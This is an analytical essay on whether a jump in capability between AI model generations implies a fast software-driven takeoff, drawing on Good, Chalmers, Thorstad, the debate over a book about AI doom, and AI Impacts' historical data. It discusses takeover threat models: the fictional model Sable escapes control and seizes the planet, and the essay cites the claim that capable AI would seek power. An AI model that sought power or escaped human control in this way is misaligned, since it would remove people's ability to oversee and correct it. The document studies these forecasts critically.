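# Does a capability jump between AI generations imply a fast software-driven takeoff?

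## Model generations, takeoff speed and the software feedback loop

In artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff means the period in which AI systems go from roughly human-level ability to far above it. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have long disagreed about what would drive it and how long it would last, with answers ranging from minutes to centuries. In a software-driven takeoff, AI systems speed up AI research by finding better algorithms, data and code while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. Some forecasters expect the next model to be far more capable and infer from that single jump that such a takeoff will follow. Whether they are right to infer this depends partly on how developers make a stronger model.

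### What changes from one model generation to the next

A model generation is a newly trained AI model that replaces its developer's previous best one. Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers inside a network until it predicts text well. This requires a lot of hardware, and the largest training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call the hardware, and the use of it, compute. Developers divide their compute between training models, running finished models, and testing research ideas in experiments, so using more for one leaves less for the others.

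A new generation may be better because its developer used more training compute, or because researchers found algorithms that get more out of each unit of compute. The training data may also be larger or better chosen, and much of it is now synthetic, meaning that other models generated it. Further training after the main run can also improve a model. In mathematics and programming, models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. Developers can repeat this further training on the same underlying model, so generations are less distinct than version numbers suggest.

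Gains in hardware and algorithms multiply. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that rate, a developer that waits nine months and also triples its hardware trains with the equivalent of twelve times the earlier compute, a factor of four from software and three from chips. But the two factors are not fully independent. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saves a lot at high levels of compute and rather little at low levels, so part of what looks like software progress may exist only because the hardware grew.

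A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the resources that went into it. For language models, the error is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss L falls as a power of training compute C, roughly L = (C₀/C)^0.05, where C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11 per cent. Developers can use this relationship to predict a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones. To predict whether an 11 per cent lower loss will enable a model to find the bug in a failed experiment, they need separate evidence about how loss translates into ability.

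### Good's argument

The idea that better machines would build better machines is much older than language models. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a still better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to rely on vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess, but he wrongly expected it to arrive before 2000.

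The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the reasoning as three premises in *The Singularity*: there will be AI of at least human level; soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the last premise. If people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine is better than people at designing machines. It can then design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design, including itself, and its successor can do the same.

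This argument does not establish how fast AI will improve. Chalmers stipulates that "soon after" means within decades, while allowing that "within years" would not be unreasonable. A series of ever more intelligent machines could also improve only modestly in total. For example, a score that rises from 100 to 110, then to 115, then to 117.5, with each gain half the last, keeps rising but never reaches 120. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" very broadly to mean AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help more. His definition includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement in this sense is already under way, but that is little evidence about how fast takeoff will be.

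In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom expressed the rate of change in a system's intelligence as "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the effort, weighted by skill, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, so when it is high, a lot of effort produces only a small gain.

If outside researchers supply constant effort against constant resistance, the fraction gives linear growth in intelligence. Suppose the system then passes what Bostrom calls the crossover, where it supplies most of the effort itself, and effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. With constant resistance, growth becomes exponential. If resistance also grows in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear again. If resistance grows faster than that, progress slows down, even though each version of the system is a better researcher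 than the one before.

Good's argument concerns only the formula's numerator, but a fast takeoff also requires a claim about the denominator. The formula provides no evidence about either. It also assumes a scale for measuring intelligence, and the choice of scale can change the answer. As Ord points out, chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength.

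### Hardware and software

An AI system could improve its successors through better chips or better software. Older versions of the feedback loop argument relied on chips. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, made the argument in 1985, and Chalmers calls the result a speed explosion. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that AI systems do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Physical limits would stop the process before then. Faster thinking is also different from better thinking, and Chalmers notes that a speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion, or the reverse.

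The calculation leaves out the time it takes to manufacture hardware. Chan and colleagues observe that better chips mostly reach researchers only after cycles of manufacturing and construction that last years. Ord says the longest hardware loops take decades, and gives the example of a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits. Software avoids this delay because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost as soon as it exists.

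How much time that saves depends on which piece of software the AI improves. According to Ord, better methods for the main training run take months to produce gains. Redesigning a scaffold, the program that wraps around a model and gives it tools and instructions, can take seconds. But Ord expects the fastest loops to stop producing gains early, because rewriting the scaffold doesn't change the model itself. A loop that keeps producing large gains probably has to include training, so it can only move as fast as training runs do unless the AI finds ways to shorten them.

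Software also affects the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day. They count about 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, which is the average that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. This gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million with a tenfold margin of error either way, compared with the thousands of people frontier companies employ. The estimate assumes AI systems that match experts and cost no more to run than today's. Under those assumptions, software that halves the compute needed to run a model doubles this workforce without new chips. The rate of discovery would not necessarily rise in proportion to the number of researchers, because they would all share one stock of compute for their experiments.

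Feedback of this sort is common in technology. For example, better chips run better chip-design tools, but this has not led to explosive growth in the chip industry. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ in how much of the development work the product itself does. While AI systems handle a small part of research, a better system speeds up only that part, and the rest still depends on how fast people work. As AI's share grows, each advance speeds up more of the process. The automation threshold is the point at which AI can do all the work of AI research, or enough of it that human labour no longer limits the pace.

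### Jumps, discontinuities and fast takeoffs

People who say that AI will "take off" after the next model may mean any of three things. A capability jump is a large gain from one model generation to the next, whether or not it was predictable from the earlier trend. A discontinuity is a gain well above that trend. A fast takeoff is a rapid transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level.

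The usual way to measure a discontinuity comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human performance across most tasks) counts how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. Computer chess jumped by a bit over five years' worth of progress in 2007. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and one of 100 or more "large", so the chess jump is too small for either label. Extrapolating the earlier trend takes judgment, and two people who fit different trends to the same history will disagree about whether there was a discontinuity.

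Progress can be both continuous and fast. If an index of AI ability has doubled every month for years, and human level is 1, the index will reach 64 six months after AI reaches human level. Extrapolating the trend would have predicted each value, so there is no discontinuity, but if 64 counts as far above human level, the takeoff lasted half a year. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives a milder example. In 2014, one family of image generators produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018 their faces were nearly photorealistic, although no project along the way leapt far ahead of the one before it.

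Slow progress can also follow a jump. Suppose a test score rises by 2 points a year until a new model adds 30 points at once. That jump equals fifteen years of progress, which AI Impacts would class as a moderate discontinuity. If the score then goes back to rising by 2 points a year, the next 30 points take another fifteen years. Infrequent releases can produce large jumps without any discontinuity. If a developer's research advances by 10 points a year and it releases a model every three years, each model adds 30 points but stays on the trend.

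### Definitions of takeoff speed

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how much calendar time a system takes to go from roughly human-level intelligence to vastly exceeding the combined intelligence of present-day humanity. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Recent writers count slower takeoffs as fast. Chan and colleagues are concerned with years of advances compressed "into months or less". By that usage, a fast takeoff lasts months at most, while a gradual one lasts years.

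*Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, defines takeoff by the growth of world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent, so in a slow takeoff the world gets a few years of very rapid growth before growth becomes explosive. Historically, output has hardly ever skipped the slower doubling. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many, and found them only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

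Christiano's definition has the advantage that nobody needs to decide when a machine is "human-level", but it can mislead about the technology, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains. If AI accounts for 0.02 per cent of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent, world growth in successive years is about 3, 5, 20 and 142 per cent. No four-year doubling is complete before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as "fast" under Christiano's definition, even though the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

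The old dispute was also partly about who would be in the lead. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", also known as "foom", a single system outstrips the rest of the world's capacity to control it. The economist Robin Hanson rejected that picture and expected many projects to advance more or less together. His position is usually called "slow takeoff", even though *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* records that he also argued AI could make the economy double in a matter of months.

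### From scaling to a jump, and from a jump to acceleration

The argument that a stronger next model will lead to a runaway takeoff has two steps, which require different evidence. The first step is that training with more compute and better algorithms produces a much more capable model. Scaling laws and measurements of how much successive models have differed are relevant to this step.

The other inference is from a capability jump to self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in human labour or hardware. For this to happen, the new model must be able to do AI research, and each round of improvement must produce enough further improvement to more than offset the growing difficulty of the problems. Economists summarise this balance in a single number, the returns to research effort. The speed in calendar time also depends on the generation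 time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes.

A capability jump and faster AI research could each happen without the other. A developer might release a model that is the largest jump in the field's history, yet research might continue at its old pace because a shortage of chips still limited experiments. Research might also accelerate through many small improvements, none large enough to be called a jump.

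## The inference as it is made and the premises it leaves out

People who expect the next model to set off a runaway takeoff seldom write out every step of their reasoning. A dispute over a 2025 book exposed some of the missing steps. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that an AI more intelligent than all of humanity together, built with anything like current techniques, would kill everyone. The book includes a story about a new model that is suddenly far more capable than earlier ones. Reviewers asked why anyone should expect such a leap, and whether the book's argument depended on one.

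### Sable's capability gain

Three technical advances set Sable, the model in the story, apart from its predecessors. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by AI in Context, quotes the passages that describe them. Sable has a long-term memory, so it can retain what it learns. It reasons mostly in vectors of 16,384 numbers instead of in words. It performs better the more machines it runs on, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to 200,000 brains sharing their memories.

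Galvanic, the fictional company that trained Sable, runs it on mathematical problems overnight for sixteen hours, using 200,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Each GPU produces 100 vectors per second, so the run produces more than a trillion vectors. If each vector is worth one word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 14,000 years to think as much.

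The volume is less extraordinary than it sounds. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate 10^13 tokens a day, or nearly seven trillion in sixteen hours. That is about six times Sable's output if a vector counts as a token. The new element in the story is that all the chips work as a single mind with one memory. The vector count measures how much work Sable does in a night, not how much it has improved on the previous model.

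AI in Context's video version of the story drops all three advances and makes Sable closer to a scaled-up language model that runs as many separate copies. The video's makers thought a dangerous model might not require major breakthroughs. They may be right, but then the jump has to come from scaling alone, and anyone making the inference has to estimate how large it would be.

### Whether the book needs a fast takeoff

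Clara Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares give fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defend it. By fast takeoff she meant a rapid and sharp rise from subhuman to superhuman ability on most intellectual tasks. She thought the idea needed a defence because AI progress, though fast, had followed fairly predictable scaling laws. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there.

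Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He points out that they deliberately wrote the book's story so that nothing like one happens until the AI already has full control of the planet. Their main claims are that machines can surpass people, that nobody knows how to give machines reliable goals, and that a capable AI would seek power whatever its goals were. According to Harms, none of these claims depends on how fast AI improves.

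Yudkowsky and Soares take the same position in the book's online supplement. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* they call very fast self-improvement "decently likely" but say their argument requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they describe the story as an especially slow scenario. They write that they could have had Galvanic simply tell Sable to improve itself, and that it would have been "entirely plausible" for Sable to reach superintelligence easily.

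Harms's reply successfully defends the case for danger, but it doesn't support the claim about takeoff, because an argument that doesn't depend on a claim gives no reason to believe it. Collier's complaint about takeoff therefore still holds. The supplement offers historical examples of sudden change, such as the news on 6 August 1945 that an atomic bomb had fallen on Japan. But that news surprised the public because the project was secret. The physicists who had worked on the bomb for years knew it was coming, so the public's surprise is poor evidence of a sudden jump in the underlying progress.

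In a later comment under Harms's post, Collier conceded that calling the intelligence explosion essential had been too strong. She now held that the scenario requires a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level general AI and the systems before it. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects similar remarks from other reviewers, namely the philosopher William MacAskill, the blogger Scott Alexander and the computer scientist Boaz Barak. MacAskill thinks AI could go from automating AI research to superintelligence in months or years, but sees no good argument for highly discontinuous progress on the way.

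Another commenter on the thread answered that big training runs normally combine several advances. The commenter said that between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to use tools such as web search and a programming environment, rewarded them for solving hard problems with a private scratchpad, and used large amounts of AI-generated training data. The commenter acknowledged treating several OpenAI releases as one step, and placed the Sable story at about the 80th percentile of strangeness given current trends.

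The comparison has some merit. If earlier generations also brought several large advances, then a model with three of them may be on trend, which would make it a capability jump but not a discontinuity. But the example weakens the inference from a jump to a takeoff. By the commenter's own description, GPT-5 was a very large jump, yet it did not set off a takeoff lasting months, so three breakthroughs in one generation are not enough by themselves to cause one.

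Harms has a separate answer to the demand for a discontinuity. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that people have one chance to deflect, because failure would be global and permanent. They would have only that one chance even if the asteroid resembled objects they had dealt with before. Likewise, AI ability could rise smoothly while the consequences of a mistake changed abruptly at the point where an AI became able to take over. This is a serious argument about danger, but it is not evidence about how fast AI would progress before or after that point.

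By the end of the exchange, Collier and Harms had moved closer. Collier accepts that the book's case may be plausible without a radical discontinuity, and denies only that it could be certain without one. Harms agrees that the book does not establish certainty.

### The argument from thresholds

Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares give no clear reason to expect a "clean break" between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough to be a point of no return. He guesses that they mean a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans. They confirm this in the supplement, under *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, where their best guess is that such a gap lies between present AIs and AIs that can develop their own technologies, though they allow that there may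 be none.

Their evidence is partly biological. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, but the human brain is three or four times larger. Human ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet people ended up able to go to the moon. They suggest that a model three or four times larger than today's might make a similar difference, or that it might take a new architecture and another decade. They write that nobody knows where the thresholds are or how close AI is to one.

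Yudkowsky and Christiano have long disagreed about what this comparison implies. Even if it is sound, it supports only the possibility of a threshold somewhere, not the claim that the next model will cross it. A fourfold enlargement can tell us little, as the supplement's own figures show. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is 1,200 times as many, or slightly more than five successive fourfold enlargements, each of which improved the models without causing a runaway.

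Yudkowsky and Soares's other analogy is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 100 neutrons produce 98, the reaction dies out, but if they produce 102, it grows until something stops it. The physical difference is tiny. In the same way, a slightly better AI might be the first for which each improvement leads to more than one further improvement.

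This is a good argument against assuming that a smooth trend in a model's abilities rules out an abrupt change in what those abilities lead to. But a growth factor just above 1 doesn't determine how fast that change happens. At 1.02 per generation, a quantity takes 35 generations to double, which is a tiny fraction of a second for neutrons but would be almost nine years for AI if each generation took three months. To infer a fast takeoff from crossing a threshold, one also needs to know how far above the threshold the new model is and how long each generation lasts.

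The supplement therefore doesn't fully answer Kraus's objection. It gives reasons to think that a threshold could exist, but no reason to place it at the next model and no estimate of what would happen in the first year after AI crossed it.

### Six premises

Written out in full, the argument from the next model to a fast software-driven takeoff needs something like the following premises:

1. The next model will be much more capable than the current one, by an amount stated in some unit.
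2. The gain will include the skills that AI research requires.
3. A gain of that size in those skills will take AI past the automation threshold.
4. Each round of improvement will increase research output by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.
5. Shortages of compute or data, and the time it takes to train models, will not cap progress.
6. The acceleration will last long enough to carry AI from roughly human level to far above it.

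Together, the six premises imply a fast software-driven takeoff if the cycles are short enough to fit into months, but no five of them are enough.

"Much more capable" means little without a unit. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, doubling the training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, by only about 3 per cent, so the size of a jump depends on whether it is measured in compute or loss. Another common unit is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose that AI research could run without people once the time horizon reached 64 times today's, and that every other premise held. A next model with only twice today's time horizon would not start a takeoff.

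The required gain could also be small. One contributor to the discussion in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* imagines that current language models lack only a few details, such as running continuously and forming lasting memories. If AI is just short of the automation threshold, an ordinary update would be enough to cross it. A forecast therefore has to estimate both the size of the gain and the remaining distance to the threshold.

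The inference also depends on what the model gets better at. A new model might diagnose diseases, write contracts and prove theorems far better than the old one while being no better at deciding which training experiment to run next. Most people would call this a large capability jump, and it could change medicine or law, but AI research would continue at about the same pace. Broad training makes such a sharp split unlikely, but it is easy to imagine research judgement improving more slowly than test scores.

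The automation threshold matters because partial automation can only speed up research so much. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the hypothesis that systems able to fully automate AI research would mark a critical point, after which AI would quickly develop more advanced AI. Before that point, the remaining human work limits the speed. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calculates this limit in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, following work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can run arbitrarily fast and the last tenth cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. If AI could do only half of the work, research would at most double in speed, however good the AI was at its half.

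A tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one, but it would be a one-time increase in the pace. A better model would not push the speed-up past tenfold if it still left a tenth of the work to people. Progress would keep accelerating only if AI's share of the work kept growing or reached 100%.

Software progress can slow down even when AI does all the research. The returns to research effort, r, measure how many times software efficiency (the AI capability or labour that a fixed amount of compute yields) doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose r is 0.5, so cumulative effort must quadruple for efficiency to double, and suppose each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce doing the research. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes a year and the third takes two years, because the effort required quadruples each time while the workforce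 only doubles. Progress by fully automated research accelerates only if r is above 1.

Limited compute can stop the process even when returns to effort are high. If a company with enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month replaced its staff with a million AI researchers, it could still run only 1,000 experiments a month, however many good ideas they had. The AI researchers would choose better experiments and learn more from each, so output would rise, but it might not keep rising. Training time also sets a minimum interval between generations. Some improvements may also need real-world data, such as measurements of a physical process that no simulation reproduces well enough.

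Finally, an acceleration can be real but end too soon to produce a takeoff. Suppose software efficiency doubles in six months, then in three, then in six weeks, by which time researchers have found nearly all the improvements their hardware allows. Efficiency has risen eightfold in under a year, but if superintelligence required a thousandfold rise, the acceleration would have ended far short of it.

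World population growth accelerated for a long time and then stopped accelerating. As Thorstad recounts, the population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. By 2025 it was about 8.3 billion, and demographers expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The model roughly matched past growth, but the conditions that produced that growth did not last.

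A takeoff might happen even if some of these premises are false. Many small improvements could replace a jump, or rapid growth in hardware could make up for weak returns to software research. But neither possibility would justify inferring a software-driven takeoff from the next model's abilities.

The number of premises also matters. If each of the six has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all six are true is about 26 per cent. The 80 per cent is only an illustration, and evidence for one premise can raise the odds of others, but someone who finds every step likely can still reasonably doubt the conclusion. The Sable story stipulates the capability gain, and the supplement's analogies bear mostly on whether a threshold exists. Neither estimates the returns to research or the limits that compute would impose.

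### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers was much more open about what the argument requires. In his sequence of ever more intelligent machines, each must surpass its creator by at least some fixed amount. He wrote that this works only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis and identified it as the argument's most crucial assumption.

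The result depends heavily on the thesis. If each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 rounds. If each gain is only half the one before, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the total increase never reaches 22 per cent. He allows that the thesis might fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems aren't necessarily better designers.

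Chalmers's version covers several of the six premises. The proportionality thesis serves as the premise about returns. He also saw that speed needs separate support, and says one can argue for it by adding the assumption that the AI systems run on hardware much faster than the human brain. That assumption supports faster thinking but not faster experiments or training runs, which barely figure in his argument. His sequence also starts with an AI more intelligent than any human, so he did not need to show that any particular next model would begin it.

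Chalmers thought the thesis needed to hold only for one class of systems and over a limited number of steps, as long as those steps added up to superintelligence. He also showed how to restate the argument without a general measure of intelligence. In this version, G is a capacity that amplifies itself, so systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. H is some other capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science. If G explodes, H explodes too, but only to the extent that increases in G bring increases in H.

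Under this restatement, the thing to look for in a new model is a rise in G, which for a software-driven takeoff is something like the ability to improve AI software. A jump in H, however striking, does not start a takeoff by itself. Forecasters who predict a takeoff from a model's general ability are assuming that G has risen with it.

Chalmers's main evidence was the example of Alan Turing. He argued that the difference between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. A 10 per cent gain in the relevant abilities might therefore produce gains of well over 10 per cent in the next generation.

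Thorstad makes two criticisms of this evidence. First, it comes from a single, early moment in computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. A favourable ratio at the start of a field cannot show that the ratio will persist over many rounds of self-improvement. Second, Chalmers's example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it is far from obvious that the gap in design ability was small. Both criticisms seem right. Evidence for the proportionality thesis would have to come from systems near the point where a takeoff is supposed to begin, and measure how good those systems are at improving AI.

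Thorstad's wider case against an intelligence explosion is more mixed. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and focuses on the claim that its growth would then accelerate for a long time. He says this claim is extraordinary, so its defenders need strong evidence. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy catches come first. Drug companies won US approval for more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so the industry had to spend far more on it to keep up with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

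Falling research productivity does not rule out acceleration, though. The semiconductor industry kept improving its chips at a roughly constant rate by increasing its research inputs as fast as ideas became harder to find. In a software feedback loop, progress increases the inputs, because more efficient software can run more AI researchers on the same chips. We need numbers to tell which effect is stronger, and the pond analogy doesn't provide them. Thorstad's examples are a good reason to ask for those numbers, but they don't show that r for AI software is below 1.

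He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than its inputs. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This comparison depends partly on the choice of scale, as Ord's remark about chess ratings shows, but it is still a fair reason not to treat growth in an input as growth in ability.

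Thorstad considers sudden jumps only briefly, in a footnote about "emergent" abilities, which appear abruptly as models grow. He concedes that one or more sharp leaps could in theory lead quickly to superintelligence, but says that possibility needs more argument before it deserves a non-trivial probability. He is right that emergence alone is not such an argument. The ability that appears suddenly could be arithmetic or translation, and we would learn little about G from it.

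### The Riemann hypothesis as a marker

AI in Context quotes a passage from the Sable story in which Yudkowsky and Soares write that Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. This detail became testable sooner than readers probably expected. Kraus called the hypothesis arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics, and thought it implausible that a world with an AI that capable would have no meaningful regulation and would trust the model without real safety testing.

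His review appeared in December 2025. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

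Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable, their fictional near-future model, an ability that no AI had when they wrote. An AI working with a mathematician has since proved the kind of theorem that ability would allow, so anyone who dismissed Sable because they thought no AI could soon help prove such a theorem was wrong.

The proof is weaker evidence about the size of any jump. Proving a theorem is a pass-or-fail test, so a model whose ability rises steadily can still appear to go suddenly from failure to success. The proof also came from a collaboration. Alpöge guided the approach until, in a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The result doesn't establish that a model could have done the whole job alone overnight, as Sable could.

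The proof also does not show whether mathematical ability carries over to AI research. A computer can check each step of a proof with certainty and little computation. Testing an idea for a better training method often requires an experiment, which uses scarce chips and may give an ambiguous answer. In Chalmers's terms, the proof shows a high level of H. If the same model also turned out to be much better than its predecessors at improving AI software, that would be evidence of a rise in G.

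If proving the Riemann hypothesis were in itself a sign that AI had passed the automation threshold, and the other premises held, AI progress should accelerate visibly over the following months without more hardware or human labour. In early December 2026, two weeks after the proof, it was too soon to tell whether this was happening.

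## Past jumps in technology and evolution

In the takeoff debate, people who expect a sudden change cite the atomic bomb or the difference between apes and humans as precedents, while those who expect a gradual one cite ships, chess programs and the world economy. Because either side can find examples, a systematic count is more informative than hand-picked ones. The closest to this is a study that AI Impacts researchers worked on between 2015 and 2020.

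### How AI Impacts counted jumps

AI Impacts researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty on their website and searched Google Images for steep graphs. They then looked for something measurable with a usable record, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day, and dropped many suggestions for lack of data. This left 38 trends in 21 areas.

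AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses made-up numbers to explain how to convert a jump into years. Suppose a quantity was 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention brings it to 800 today. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Choosing the old rate takes the most judgement. For each data point, the researchers decided whether earlier progress looked linear or exponential, and how far back to start. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged that the new point broke clearly from an established trend. Many records were too sparse or erratic to extrapolate with confidence.

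They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of which were of at least a hundred. Only 14 of those 39 were robust. One of the study's authors, Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events that produced them:

| Year | Event | Quantity | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
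| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
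| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one of these jumps. AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this figure probably overstates how common they are, and the researchers treat it as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Four of the ten events also concern the same subject, the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Some records, however, cover only short periods and may miss jumps outside them. Grace expects many small errors in the data, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events.

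The curve fitted to past progress can affect the estimated size of a jump more than errors in the data do. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump of 400 years of progress if ship size had been growing exponentially. But the size of British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for all ships, had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards infinity at a finite date. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

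### Nuclear weapons

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of weight of the explosive. According to Grace, it rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, which is just over eleven more doublings. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken about 5,600 years.

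AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate using fuller data, and at more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend. A straight line through the round numbers would give three million years. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but the jump is large under any plausible assumptions.

The same bombs brought no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that building one more early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the whole cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs that existed by 1946 raises this to $111,000. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb.

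AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they search hardest for improvements there and find many small ones. AI Impacts also argues that a threshold can make a technical measure jump without a jump in value for money. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres a second, gunmakers would pay up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would then get a much better gun at a much higher price.

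If AI research works the same way, developers will pay heavily to reach the automation threshold early, and the first AI systems that can do a researcher's job may cost about as much to run as a researcher costs to employ. Chan and colleagues assumed running costs like today's when they estimated 20 million AI researchers. At the higher cost, the workforce would at first be much smaller.

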